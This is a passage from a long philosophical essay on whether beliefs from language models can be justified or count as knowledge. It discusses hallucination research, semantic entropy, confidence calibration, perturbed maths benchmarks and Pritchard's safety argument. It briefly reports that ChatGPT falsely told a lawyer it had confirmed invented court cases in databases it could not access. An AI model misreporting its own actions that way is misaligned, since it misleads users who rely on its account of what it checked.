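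A reliabilist can still criticise this doctor. Schmidt and Blatt are right that the process includes the user, and it should also include how she came to trust the program. Someone who believes any unlabelled program she finds will believe many bad ones, so her way of forming beliefs is unreliable even though she found a good program this time. A doctor who uses only programs that have passed independent tests has a more reliable way of choosing. On this account, reasons matter because people who look for them end up with better sources. The second doctor had no way of knowing about the falsified results, so she chose her program well even though it turned out to be a bad one.

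## Invented answers and the test of asking again

A doctor can choose a well-tested program and still get a made-up answer. Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, including invented dates, names or references, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

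Someone who asked only once would have seen a precise date and no sign that it might be wrong, but after asking three times they would have known that at least two of the dates were wrong, even without knowing the right one.

### Why language models invent answers

Developers first train a language model to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training would produce errors even if all the text were true. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't use other people's birthdays to work out one that the text never mentions.

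Their proof compares writing true statements with judging whether statements are true. A model that assigns a probability to every statement can also be used to judge them, by accepting only those whose probability is above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which the model writes falsehoods is at least about twice its error rate in judging, when half of the statements it judges are true and half are false. If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the model will often misjudge them, and so it will often write false ones.

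They also derive a minimum error rate for facts of this kind, roughly the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more she has not seen at all.

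The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, so hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers grade their models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

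Suppose a model can answer 78 of 100 questions and has no basis for answering the other 22. It scores 78% if it answers "I don't know" to those 22, and 82% if it guesses and gets four right. The guessing version ranks higher on the benchmark, although it gives 18 wrong answers and the cautious version gives none. The four extra points come from lucky answers, like the guess that the number of stars is even.

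Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of −1, so it is better to say "I don't know".

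### Familiar ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) examines five ways people already decide whether to believe what they read, and argues that none works well for chatbots such as ChatGPT.

One way to judge an answer is to ask whether its source is an authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people talk and no separate model of the things they talk about. He calls its output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning it is produced without concern for whether it is true. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access.

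Style is no better a guide to whether an answer is true. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they picked up the language while learning the subject, but a chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not its claims are true. The content helps only when an answer is absurd, since a plausible answer could still be invented. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name alone disproves.

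Readers can also test a source on what they already know. If a travel guide is right about their own town, they trust it about the next one. This works for human experts because it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT described a well-known argument about scientific risk fairly well and then gave terrible answers about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention.

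The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is "little better" than asking once.

Magnus does not claim to have proved that chatbots can never be trusted, and his argument about authority is weaker than the rest. He discusses a language model that developed an internal representation of the Othello board after researchers trained it on records of games. He replies that a general chatbot would have such a representation only inside its model of talk. Even if this is correct, it does not show that the chatbot's answers are unreliable, since Armstrong's thermometer is reliable without any concern for truth. Magnus's other points matter more to a reliabilist because they explain why the usual signs of a reliable source are missing. An experiment can test his claim about asking again.

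### How to measure disagreement

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed a test for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details can change them. A language model writes its answer one piece of a word at a time and usually draws each piece at random from the likely ones, so it may answer the same question differently by chance alone. When the researchers asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

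The method first asks the model the same question ten times. A second program then groups the answers by meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Without this step, answers that all named Paris in different words would look like a sign of uncertainty.

The method then calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a question x, the semantic entropy is

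SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x)

where the sum is over every group c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer to x falls in that group. In the full version, P(c | x) comes from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Many companies do not reveal these, so there is a simpler version that uses the share of the ten answers in each group. If nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

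| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Finally, the system flags every question whose entropy is above a chosen threshold. It can then warn the user, look the answer up or decline to reply.

One question in the experiment asked what the protein STARD10 does. It carries fats within cells, but the model gave different answers when asked repeatedly: that it inhibits a growth pathway, controls the cell's skeleton, suppresses genetic recombination or regulates fats. The method correctly flagged this question. It also flagged a question about when a television service launched, because some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, and the sorting program counted these as different.

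### What the experiment found

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple mathematics problems, with 400 test questions from each collection. They left out the reference passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. Six open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered the questions.

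The researchers scored each method by its AUROC, which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average. Entropy calculated from the exact wording alone scored 0.691. Showing the model several of its own answers and asking whether the main one was true scored 0.698. A separate program trained on the model's internal activity on questions with known answers scored 0.687, and it did worse on new questions from a different collection. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it does not learn from earlier questions.

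These figures count every kind of mistake, including those the model repeats each time it is asked, which the method was not meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower limit on how well it detects confabulations. Magnus was too pessimistic about asking the same chatbot again, at least for these models, though the method still put about a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order.

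Longer answers have to be checked claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who were not widely known, and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a program wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims that disagreed with the new answers were more likely to be false. This method did better overall than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

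Later results vary. *BEACON* (2026) reports that semantic entropy alone scored only 0.595 on the paper's own set of questions, compared with 0.825 for the competing detector it presents. The comparison may favour the new detector because both come from the same paper, but it shows that the success of semantic entropy depends on the questions and models.

### Stated confidence in newer models

An alternative that takes less computation is to ask a model how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This could work better for newer models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They may consider and reject several answers within a single reply, so asking again may reveal less.

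Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared the two approaches using three medium-sized open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. They measured agreement as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The table gives AUROC scores.

| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 reply | Stated confidence, 8 replies | Agreement, 8 replies | Both combined, 2 replies |
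|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Stated confidence from a single reply was useful on average, but on law questions it scored only 0.574, not much better than chance. Combining stated confidence with agreement between two replies worked better than using either measure alone with eight replies, probably because the two measures miss different mistakes.

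A confidence score can rank answers correctly and still be badly calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its scores were between 90 and 100, so a user could hardly use them to separate good answers from bad. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

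*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private questions and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Two models did better than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

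Training affects how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its success rate closely after the first stage of training, but less closely after later training with rewards, according to OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Different rewards can have the opposite effect. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident mistakes. Afterwards, the model stated low confidence in most of the answers it got wrong.

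### What asking again measures

A language model that draws its words at random can have any success rate on a single question, whereas a program that always gives the same answer to the same photograph is either always right about it or always wrong. Repeating the question gives some information about the model's rate. This rate is local reliability in a very narrow sense, because the model, the question and the wording stay the same and only chance varies.

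Queloz and Beckmann's doctor can ask the model about her patient ten times instead of looking for similar past patients. Nobody has to know the right answer or decide which earlier cases count as similar.

The groups have incompatible meanings, so at most one group can be right, and the share of the ten answers that are right can be no larger than the share in the largest group. If the answers divide 4, 3, 2 and 1, at most 40% are right. If they divide 9 and 1, then 90%, 10% or none of them are right. Wide disagreement is therefore strong evidence against any one of the answers, but agreement does not guarantee that any of them are right. To learn how often a unanimous answer is right, the user needs a record of how the model's unanimous answers to other questions turned out.

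Ten replies are also a small sample. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, all ten replies will still agree about 35% of the time. The method also does not show how rewording the question would affect the answers, though Farquhar and colleagues suggest that researchers could add rephrased questions.

### Errors that return every time

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten replies, and the entropy would then be zero. Farquhar acknowledged this in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the experiment: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

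In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if 15 randomly sampled replies all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models from the same families, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, asking again may therefore fail to reveal a growing share of their remaining errors.

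Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at separating inconsistent errors from correct answers, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for consistent errors. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the model's answers don't disagree when its error is consistent but sometimes do when it is correct. Other methods also did worse on consistent errors, which is more informative. Asking the model to judge its own answer scored between 0.67 and 0.85 for inconsistent errors and between 0.53 and 0.75 for consistent ones.

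Asking a different model works better than asking the same one again. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave one model's answers to a second model and trained a small program to detect errors from the second model's internal activity. Adding Llama3.1-70B raised the AUROC for detecting a smaller Qwen model's consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879.

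Suppose we ask a model 1,000 questions, each many times. It always gives the right answer to 820 and the same wrong answer to 50. On the other 130 its answers vary, and the first reply is right half the time. Someone who believes every first reply ends up with 115 false beliefs, while someone who believes only the answers that never vary ends up with 50 out of 870. Asking a hundred more times would not remove any of those 50. If a second model repeated a tenth of them, requiring both models to agree would leave about five. The real gain depends on the models, since two that learned from the same mistaken text could share many more errors. Even so, Magnus's doubts about asking several chatbots look too strong.

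Long answers have another weakness, because a model chooses each new word based on what it has already written. Once a biography has named the wrong university, a matching but equally wrong supervisor may predictably follow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found this pattern in small open models. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than the one that began the run, and there were nearly four times as many of them. An answer can therefore look least doubtful where one invention has led to another.

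### Pritchard's argument from safety

Duncan Pritchard, one of the philosophers who developed the idea of safety, thinks high reliability is not enough for trust. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026), he grants that generative AI, which includes language models, usually gives accurate answers, but he argues that trusting it still does not provide knowledge.

Pritchard first considers what makes an object trustworthy. Suppose a parachute opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Pritchard says nobody should trust it, because it could easily fail to open. Trustworthiness requires safety, meaning that the desired outcome could not easily have failed to occur.

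He then argues that knowledge requires safety too. Someone with a national lottery ticket believes it has lost, simply because the odds against winning are enormous. The belief is almost certainly true, but most people would say the ticket holder does not know it yet. A few balls could have fallen differently, and the same reasoning would have led to a false belief. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

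Finally, Pritchard argues that generative AI is unsafe. It may invent a source in the middle of an otherwise accurate reply, or describe one picture correctly and fail with another that looks identical to people. When a user points out an invention, the system usually admits it at once. He thinks this shows that it was never aiming at the truth. It imitates what an expert would say, which is usually true, but because it is indifferent to truth, it can easily produce falsehoods. So someone who believes something only because a generative AI system said so does not know it.

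The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support, for example from checking the sources. He also does not rule out that future systems could be trustworthy.

In *Chinese Chat Room*, Šekrst (2024) argues that language models can count as generally reliable in the reliabilist's sense, provided they have measures against hallucination, such as looking facts up. Pritchard could accept this, because he denies that this kind of reliability is enough. He also mentions Orestis Palermos's (2015) argument that reliability, on some interpretations, implies safety. Pritchard doubts this, and replies that by reliability he means only a high probability of true results.

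### Which answers could easily have been false?

The parachute is a poor illustration because much of our reaction to it comes from the stakes. A skydiver would refuse a 1% chance of death whether the parachute nearly fails on every jump or opens perfectly on 99 jumps and tears on the next. Pritchard notes that skydivers carry a reserve, but a reserve also makes failure less probable. If each parachute fails independently one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000.

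The lottery shows the difference between safety and probability much better. In a lottery with ten million tickets, someone who concludes from the odds that their ticket lost is wrong less often than someone who reads the result in a newspaper that misprints one result in 100,000. Yet only the newspaper reader seems to know that the ticket lost. This supports Pritchard's claim that a high success rate is not enough for knowledge.

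Pritchard's claim about generative AI is harder to accept in its general form. Newspapers make many mistakes, but he considers only lottery results in respected ones. AI answers should be described just as narrowly. Kalai and colleagues note that large language models seldom make mistakes about frequently mentioned facts, such as Einstein's birthday. A model that gives that date correctly every time, however the question is worded, could not easily have given a wrong one. But three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday produced three wrong dates.

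Pritchard could answer that someone who simply trusts a chatbot forms both beliefs in the same way, so a mistake about Kalai counts against the belief about Einstein. This raises the generality problem again, because the answer depends on how we describe that way of forming beliefs. If it is "accepting whatever a chatbot says", Pritchard is right that it easily leads to false beliefs. But accepting whatever any newspaper says also easily leads to false beliefs, and Pritchard thinks someone who does that can learn the lottery result. His argument works for questions that the model answers inconsistently or often gets wrong, but it has not been shown to work for every question.

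The comparison with a lottery is most exact when the system gives nine right answers for every wrong one. A user who asks once will probably read a right answer. That answer is locally reliable at 90%, but it could easily have been false, because a different random draw could have given a wrong one.

### Believing only stable answers

A user can avoid some of this danger by believing an answer only if it stays the same when she asks again. Her belief then rests on the answer's stability as well as its source. If the answer is true and the model would almost always give it, a different random draw could not easily have misled her.

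Random variation between replies is only one way an answer can go wrong. Suppose only one web page in the training text mentioned a person's birthday, and it was correct, but its author nearly typed another date. The model might give the right date every time, even though it could easily have given the wrong one. A user who believes stable answers will also believe errors that the model repeats consistently. Her method is therefore unsafe in subjects where such errors are common, if mistakes on other questions count against it. In a subject where they are very rare, a true and stable answer has a good claim to be knowledge.

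Asking again matters under Pritchard's own test, which is whether a belief formed in a given way could easily have been false, because it changes the way she forms her belief. This holds even though, as he may object, ten replies from one model are not independent support in the way that a library is. Checking for agreement from a different model or a published source would change her method further, since these are less likely to share the first model's mistakes.

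A product could do some of this for the user. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that average accuracy is not enough to justify relying on a particular output. They say a system should also indicate when an answer is uncertain or outside its reliable scope, and tell the user what to do about it. Users must also be able to inspect the evidence for a claim and challenge it. A warning based on semantic entropy could meet part of the first requirement, but it would miss errors that the system repeats consistently. Links to sources are more useful for those errors, if they support the claim in question.

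### Justification without knowledge

Pritchard's argument is about knowledge and appropriate trust, and does not show that beliefs based on AI answers are unjustified. Reasoning from lottery odds is extremely reliable, so on Goldman's theory the ticket holder is justified in believing that the ticket has lost, even without knowing it. A doctor could likewise be justified in believing a diagnosis that could easily have been wrong. Someone who thinks people should believe only what they know would reject this, but would also have to criticise the ticket holder.

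If the doctor asks the same question ten times and gets four diagnoses, split 4, 3, 2 and 1, at least six of the replies are wrong, assuming that only one diagnosis can be right. This disagreement undermines her justification for believing whichever diagnosis she read first, however well the model scored on its benchmark.

The case of a doctor who asks only once, and never sees the other nine replies, is less clear. Her evidence is the same as it would be if all ten agreed, so an internalist will say she is equally justified in both cases. A reliabilist who measures the model's reliability across all its diagnoses will agree, but one who measures it only across replies to this question will not. If the process that forms her belief includes how she uses the model, there is a further reason to criticise her. A doctor who asks again when it would take only a minute, and withholds judgement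 when the answers differ, forms fewer false beliefs than one who accepts the first reply.

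## School mathematics problems with the details changed

Repeating a question shows how much chance affects a model's answer, but it cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Changing the details of the question sometimes reveals such mistakes. A model that can work out the cost of a phone call should still get the right answer if the call is longer, the caller has another name, or the problem mentions the colour of the phone.

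Researchers who change the details of problems have mostly used GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test problems.

### One problem and its variants

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They listed the values that could fill each blank and set conditions to ensure a sensible answer, such as a whole number. They then generated 50 versions of each problem, or 5,000 in all. They also made the problems easier or harder by removing or adding clauses, as in this example about a 60-minute phone call.

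| Version | Price of the call | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause removed | $0.60 a minute | $36 |
| Basic version | $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes | $31 |
| One clause added | As above, then falling to $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Two clauses added | As above, with 25% off any bill over $10 | $18 |

Another set of problems contained a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so he has 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

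The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 25 models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
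| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in a problem had little effect on accuracy, and changing the numbers had more. Adding an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by far the most, even for the strongest models. Some models still failed after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. If so, the models reached many of their correct answers by pattern-matching.

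### Which of the 2024 drops were real?

The drops in score when names and numbers are changed are weaker evidence than they look. A model that solves 85% of such problems in the long run could easily score from 78% to 92% on a particular set of 100. Fifty versions of one problem also don't count as 50 independent tests, because a model that does poorly on one version will probably do poorly on the others.

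Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for this. Only eight showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in about half of the eight. When the models wrote a short computer program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, large numbers no longer made a significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under other statistical assumptions.

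This criticism applies only to new names and numbers. Długosz and colleagues did not re-test the irrelevant clauses. Those clauses lowered accuracy by 15 to 63 points for the models in the table, which is too much for chance to explain.

### Later models

The scores above come from older models, and later models do better on some of these changes. Golsefid (2026), *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the four models tested, weighted so that larger changes to the text count for more.

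| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 |

The irrelevant sentences barely affected the two stronger models, both from 2025. However, these sentences may have been less distracting than the clauses used in 2024. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested on both, lost 21 points here but about 38 in the earlier test. A direct comparison is impossible because the original problems with irrelevant clauses were never released, as Qu and Gomes (2026) note in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*.

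A model that does well in one setting may do worse in another. *BanglaMATH* (2025) used problems in Bangla for pupils in grades 6 to 8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 20% of its accuracy when the researchers added two irrelevant details. Adding more irrelevant material can lower accuracy further. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta's accuracy on individual reasoning steps fell from 43% with one irrelevant item to 19% with fifteen.

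Changing the names and numbers in a problem now lowers models' scores only slightly. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models including OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The models scored between 0.5 and 5.2 points lower on the GSM-Symbolic problems than on GSM8K, with an average drop of 2.4 points.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) went further and scrambled the text of difficult competition problems. The models had to solve problems with reversed words, two problems mixed together, or text written in a zigzag, and were told how to decode them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of their accuracy, while some open models lost more than half of theirs. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled questions, which lowered its score without producing wrong answers that someone might trust.

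Questions that have no answer remain a serious weakness. The models in Golsefid's test detected missing information over 90% of the time, but the three in the table detected an impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that o3 solved all 213 ordinary problems in each of five attempts, but also gave solutions to 29% of the nonsensical ones. A user who accidentally writes an impossible question may therefore get a confident answer from a model with a perfect record on ordinary questions.

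### When the altered problem is harder or unclear

A model may score lower on altered problems because they are harder, rather than because it relied on surface resemblance. Adding two clauses to the phone problem adds two steps, and a person would make more mistakes on the longer version too.

Singh and colleagues tried to avoid this by changing a problem's story while keeping its numbers and answer. A plague that infects people might become a rumour that spreads. When they rewrote the GSM-Symbolic problems, the average drop in score from GSM8K grew from 2.4 to 8.3 points. But they had discarded many of the rewritten problems that three older models all solved. This made the remaining problems harder than a random selection, so the drop overstates the effect of changing the story.

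Some altered problems are also ambiguous. In one example from Singh and colleagues, Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop, buys four packets of crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In the harder version, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets at the same prices and ended up with 1% of her money as change. The answer is again 1,088 if she started with $1,100, but 1,099 if she spent that much. A model that answered 1,099 would have read the problem more literally than its writers did.

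The irrelevant clauses have a similar weakness. One problem in *GSM-Symbolic* is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The plan does not affect the price, but a reader may reasonably wonder why it is mentioned, since school problems rarely include information that pupils are not supposed to use.

People make this kind of mistake too. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told primary-school children how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the children combined the numbers to get an answer. The kiwi mistake doesn't show that a model cannot reason, just as this result doesn't show that children cannot add.

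To see what goes wrong, Qu and Gomes examined activity inside Llama-3.3-70B just before it gave an answer. This open model processes text in 80 successive layers. By layer 22, names such as "Janet" and "ducks" had largely disappeared, leaving an outline of the problem. By layer 36, the model had planned which operations to carry out. The particular numbers appeared around layer 40, and the last layers computed the result.

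The researchers wrote their own problems containing irrelevant clauses and traced the failures to the planning stage. Some components that carry information between parts of the text used the irrelevant clause. Strengthening the components that worked against the wrong plan corrected about half the failures.

The model therefore had an orderly way of solving problems, with a weakness at one step. This is better for users than if it merely imitated old solutions, because it suggests where errors will occur. They have more reason to worry about an answer if their question includes details that may not matter.

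### Test questions in the training data

GSM8K is public, so its questions and answers can end up in the text that models learn from, which is called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions in a test and can solve 70% of the rest. It gets 300 plus 490 right and scores 79%, but it would solve only 70% of new questions of the same kind. Contamination has raised its general reliability, as measured by the test, without raising its local reliability for someone with a new question.

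In the 2024 experiment, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a possible sign of contamination. Larger numbers in the new versions could also explain some of the difference. Singh and colleagues found more direct evidence while checking their own rewritten problems. In some, the numbers had changed by mistake, so the original answer was no longer right. Models sometimes gave that answer anyway, so they seem to have got it from somewhere other than the question.

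The same researchers also rewrote problems from outside GSM8K. Models scored about 5% lower on the rewritten problems from a set released in 2022, only slightly lower on those from a 2024 set, and no lower on those from a November 2025 set. Contamination would produce this pattern, because older questions have had more time to end up in training data. But the three sets test different skills, so the evidence is only suggestive.

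A memorised answer can still be a good answer. Goldman counted memory among the reliable processes, and someone who asks a model a famous question may get a better answer from its memory than from its arithmetic. Contamination is a reason to distrust the score as a guide to new questions, but not to distrust a correct answer the model learned from a good source.

Researchers can avoid contamination by writing new questions after a model's training has ended or by having a program generate them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a generator called iGSM, which can produce problems with more than 90 trillion different solution structures. It uses arithmetic in which numbers start again from 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 = 16. The generator also keeps every step of the correct solution, so a program can check a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

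### The broken calculator

Mathematical answers raise a difficulty for the idea of safety. Bin Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* discusses an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that shows numbers at random. It happens to show 156, which is correct. Mathema got the right answer by luck and does not know that 12 × 13 = 156. But that equation could not have been false, so the belief passes the simple safety test, however bad the calculator is.

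Pritchard repairs the safety condition by counting every belief the person might have formed on the same basis. The calculator could easily have shown 157, which is wrong, and Mathema would have believed it, so Mathema's actual belief is unsafe. Timothy Williamson also counts similar beliefs formed in similar ways.

The difference between these versions matters if the calculator is instead stuck and always shows 156. Asking it for 12 × 13 again will never reveal the fault, but asking for 12 × 14 will. Repeating a question tests whether the same method could easily have given a different answer to it, while changing the details tests whether the method could easily have given a false answer to a similar question.

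A stuck calculator and a printed multiplication table both always give 156 for 12 × 13, but the table's answer is no accident, because somebody worked it out. Similarly, a model's failure on altered questions does not prove that it got the original right by luck. It may have remembered the original answer and guessed the others. The user usually cannot tell whether the model remembered an answer or guessed it.

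*GSM-Symbolic* has 50 versions of each of 100 problem templates, so a model's success rate could be calculated for each template. These rates would be more informative than the overall average. Suppose a model gets 80% of all 5,000 problems right. It might get every version right for 80 templates and every version wrong for the other 20, in which case its answers for the first 80 templates could not easily have been false. Or it might get 40 of the 50 versions right for every template, in which case any of its answers could easily have been false.

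Someone with a single question can use the same idea without knowing the answer. If a model's answer for the price of the phone call is $31, she can double every price in the question and ask again. If the new answer is not $62, at least one of the two answers is wrong. She can also delete a detail she is sure is irrelevant and see whether the answer stays the same. In the kiwi problem, the answer would have changed from 185 to 190 if the model solved the simpler version correctly. These checks miss mistakes that affect both versions in the same way, such as multiplying every price by the wrong number of minutes.

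### Which questions are similar?

The repaired safety condition needs a rule for which beliefs count. If too many count, hardly anyone knows anything, because people could easily have been wrong about something. Zhao describes a case by Sven Bernecker in which Mia asks a customer in a football bar how a match ended, and he correctly tells her it was a draw. The bar's customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about the score. Mia seems to know that the match was a draw, even though the customer could easily have told her a wrong score instead and left her with a false belief.

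A defender of safety could reply that two beliefs are close only if they answer the same question. "It was a draw" and "it was 1–1" answer different questions, so the possible mistake about the score doesn't count against Mia. A possible answer of 157 does count against Mathema's random calculator, since 156 and 157 answer the same question. But 12 × 13 and 12 × 14 are different questions, so a calculator stuck at 156 would still count as safe on 12 × 13. The rule is too narrow for machines that can be right about one question and wrong about the next.

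A more promising question is whether the same procedure is supposed to produce both answers. A calculator multiplies 12 by 14 the same way it multiplies 12 by 13, so a failure on one is evidence about the other. This is the generality problem again, and solving it for a language model requires some knowledge of the procedure the model uses.

Zhao's own objection is that a belief can pass even the repaired test and still be true only by luck. Suppose Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for British intelligence, whether the service secretly keeps human brains alive in vats. Novak wrongly believes that it does, but lies to protect the secret and tells Roger that it does not. Novak's answer is true and could not easily have been false, because the technology does not exist. Novak is reliable about everything else, but Roger's belief is true only because Novak was mistaken and then lied.

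A solution can also contain two mistakes that cancel out. If they cancel in every version of the problem, changing the details will not reveal them, and only someone who reads the solution will notice.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Reading a model's solutions can lead to a very different judgment of its ability than checking only its final answers. By early 2025, leading models did about as well as the best human contestants in some competitions that require only a numerical answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition that requires full proofs. They began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models they tested could not have been trained on them.

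Each of 11 models tried every problem four times. Two graders, from a group of four experts with experience at or near the level of a national olympiad team, marked each solution out of seven. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2.

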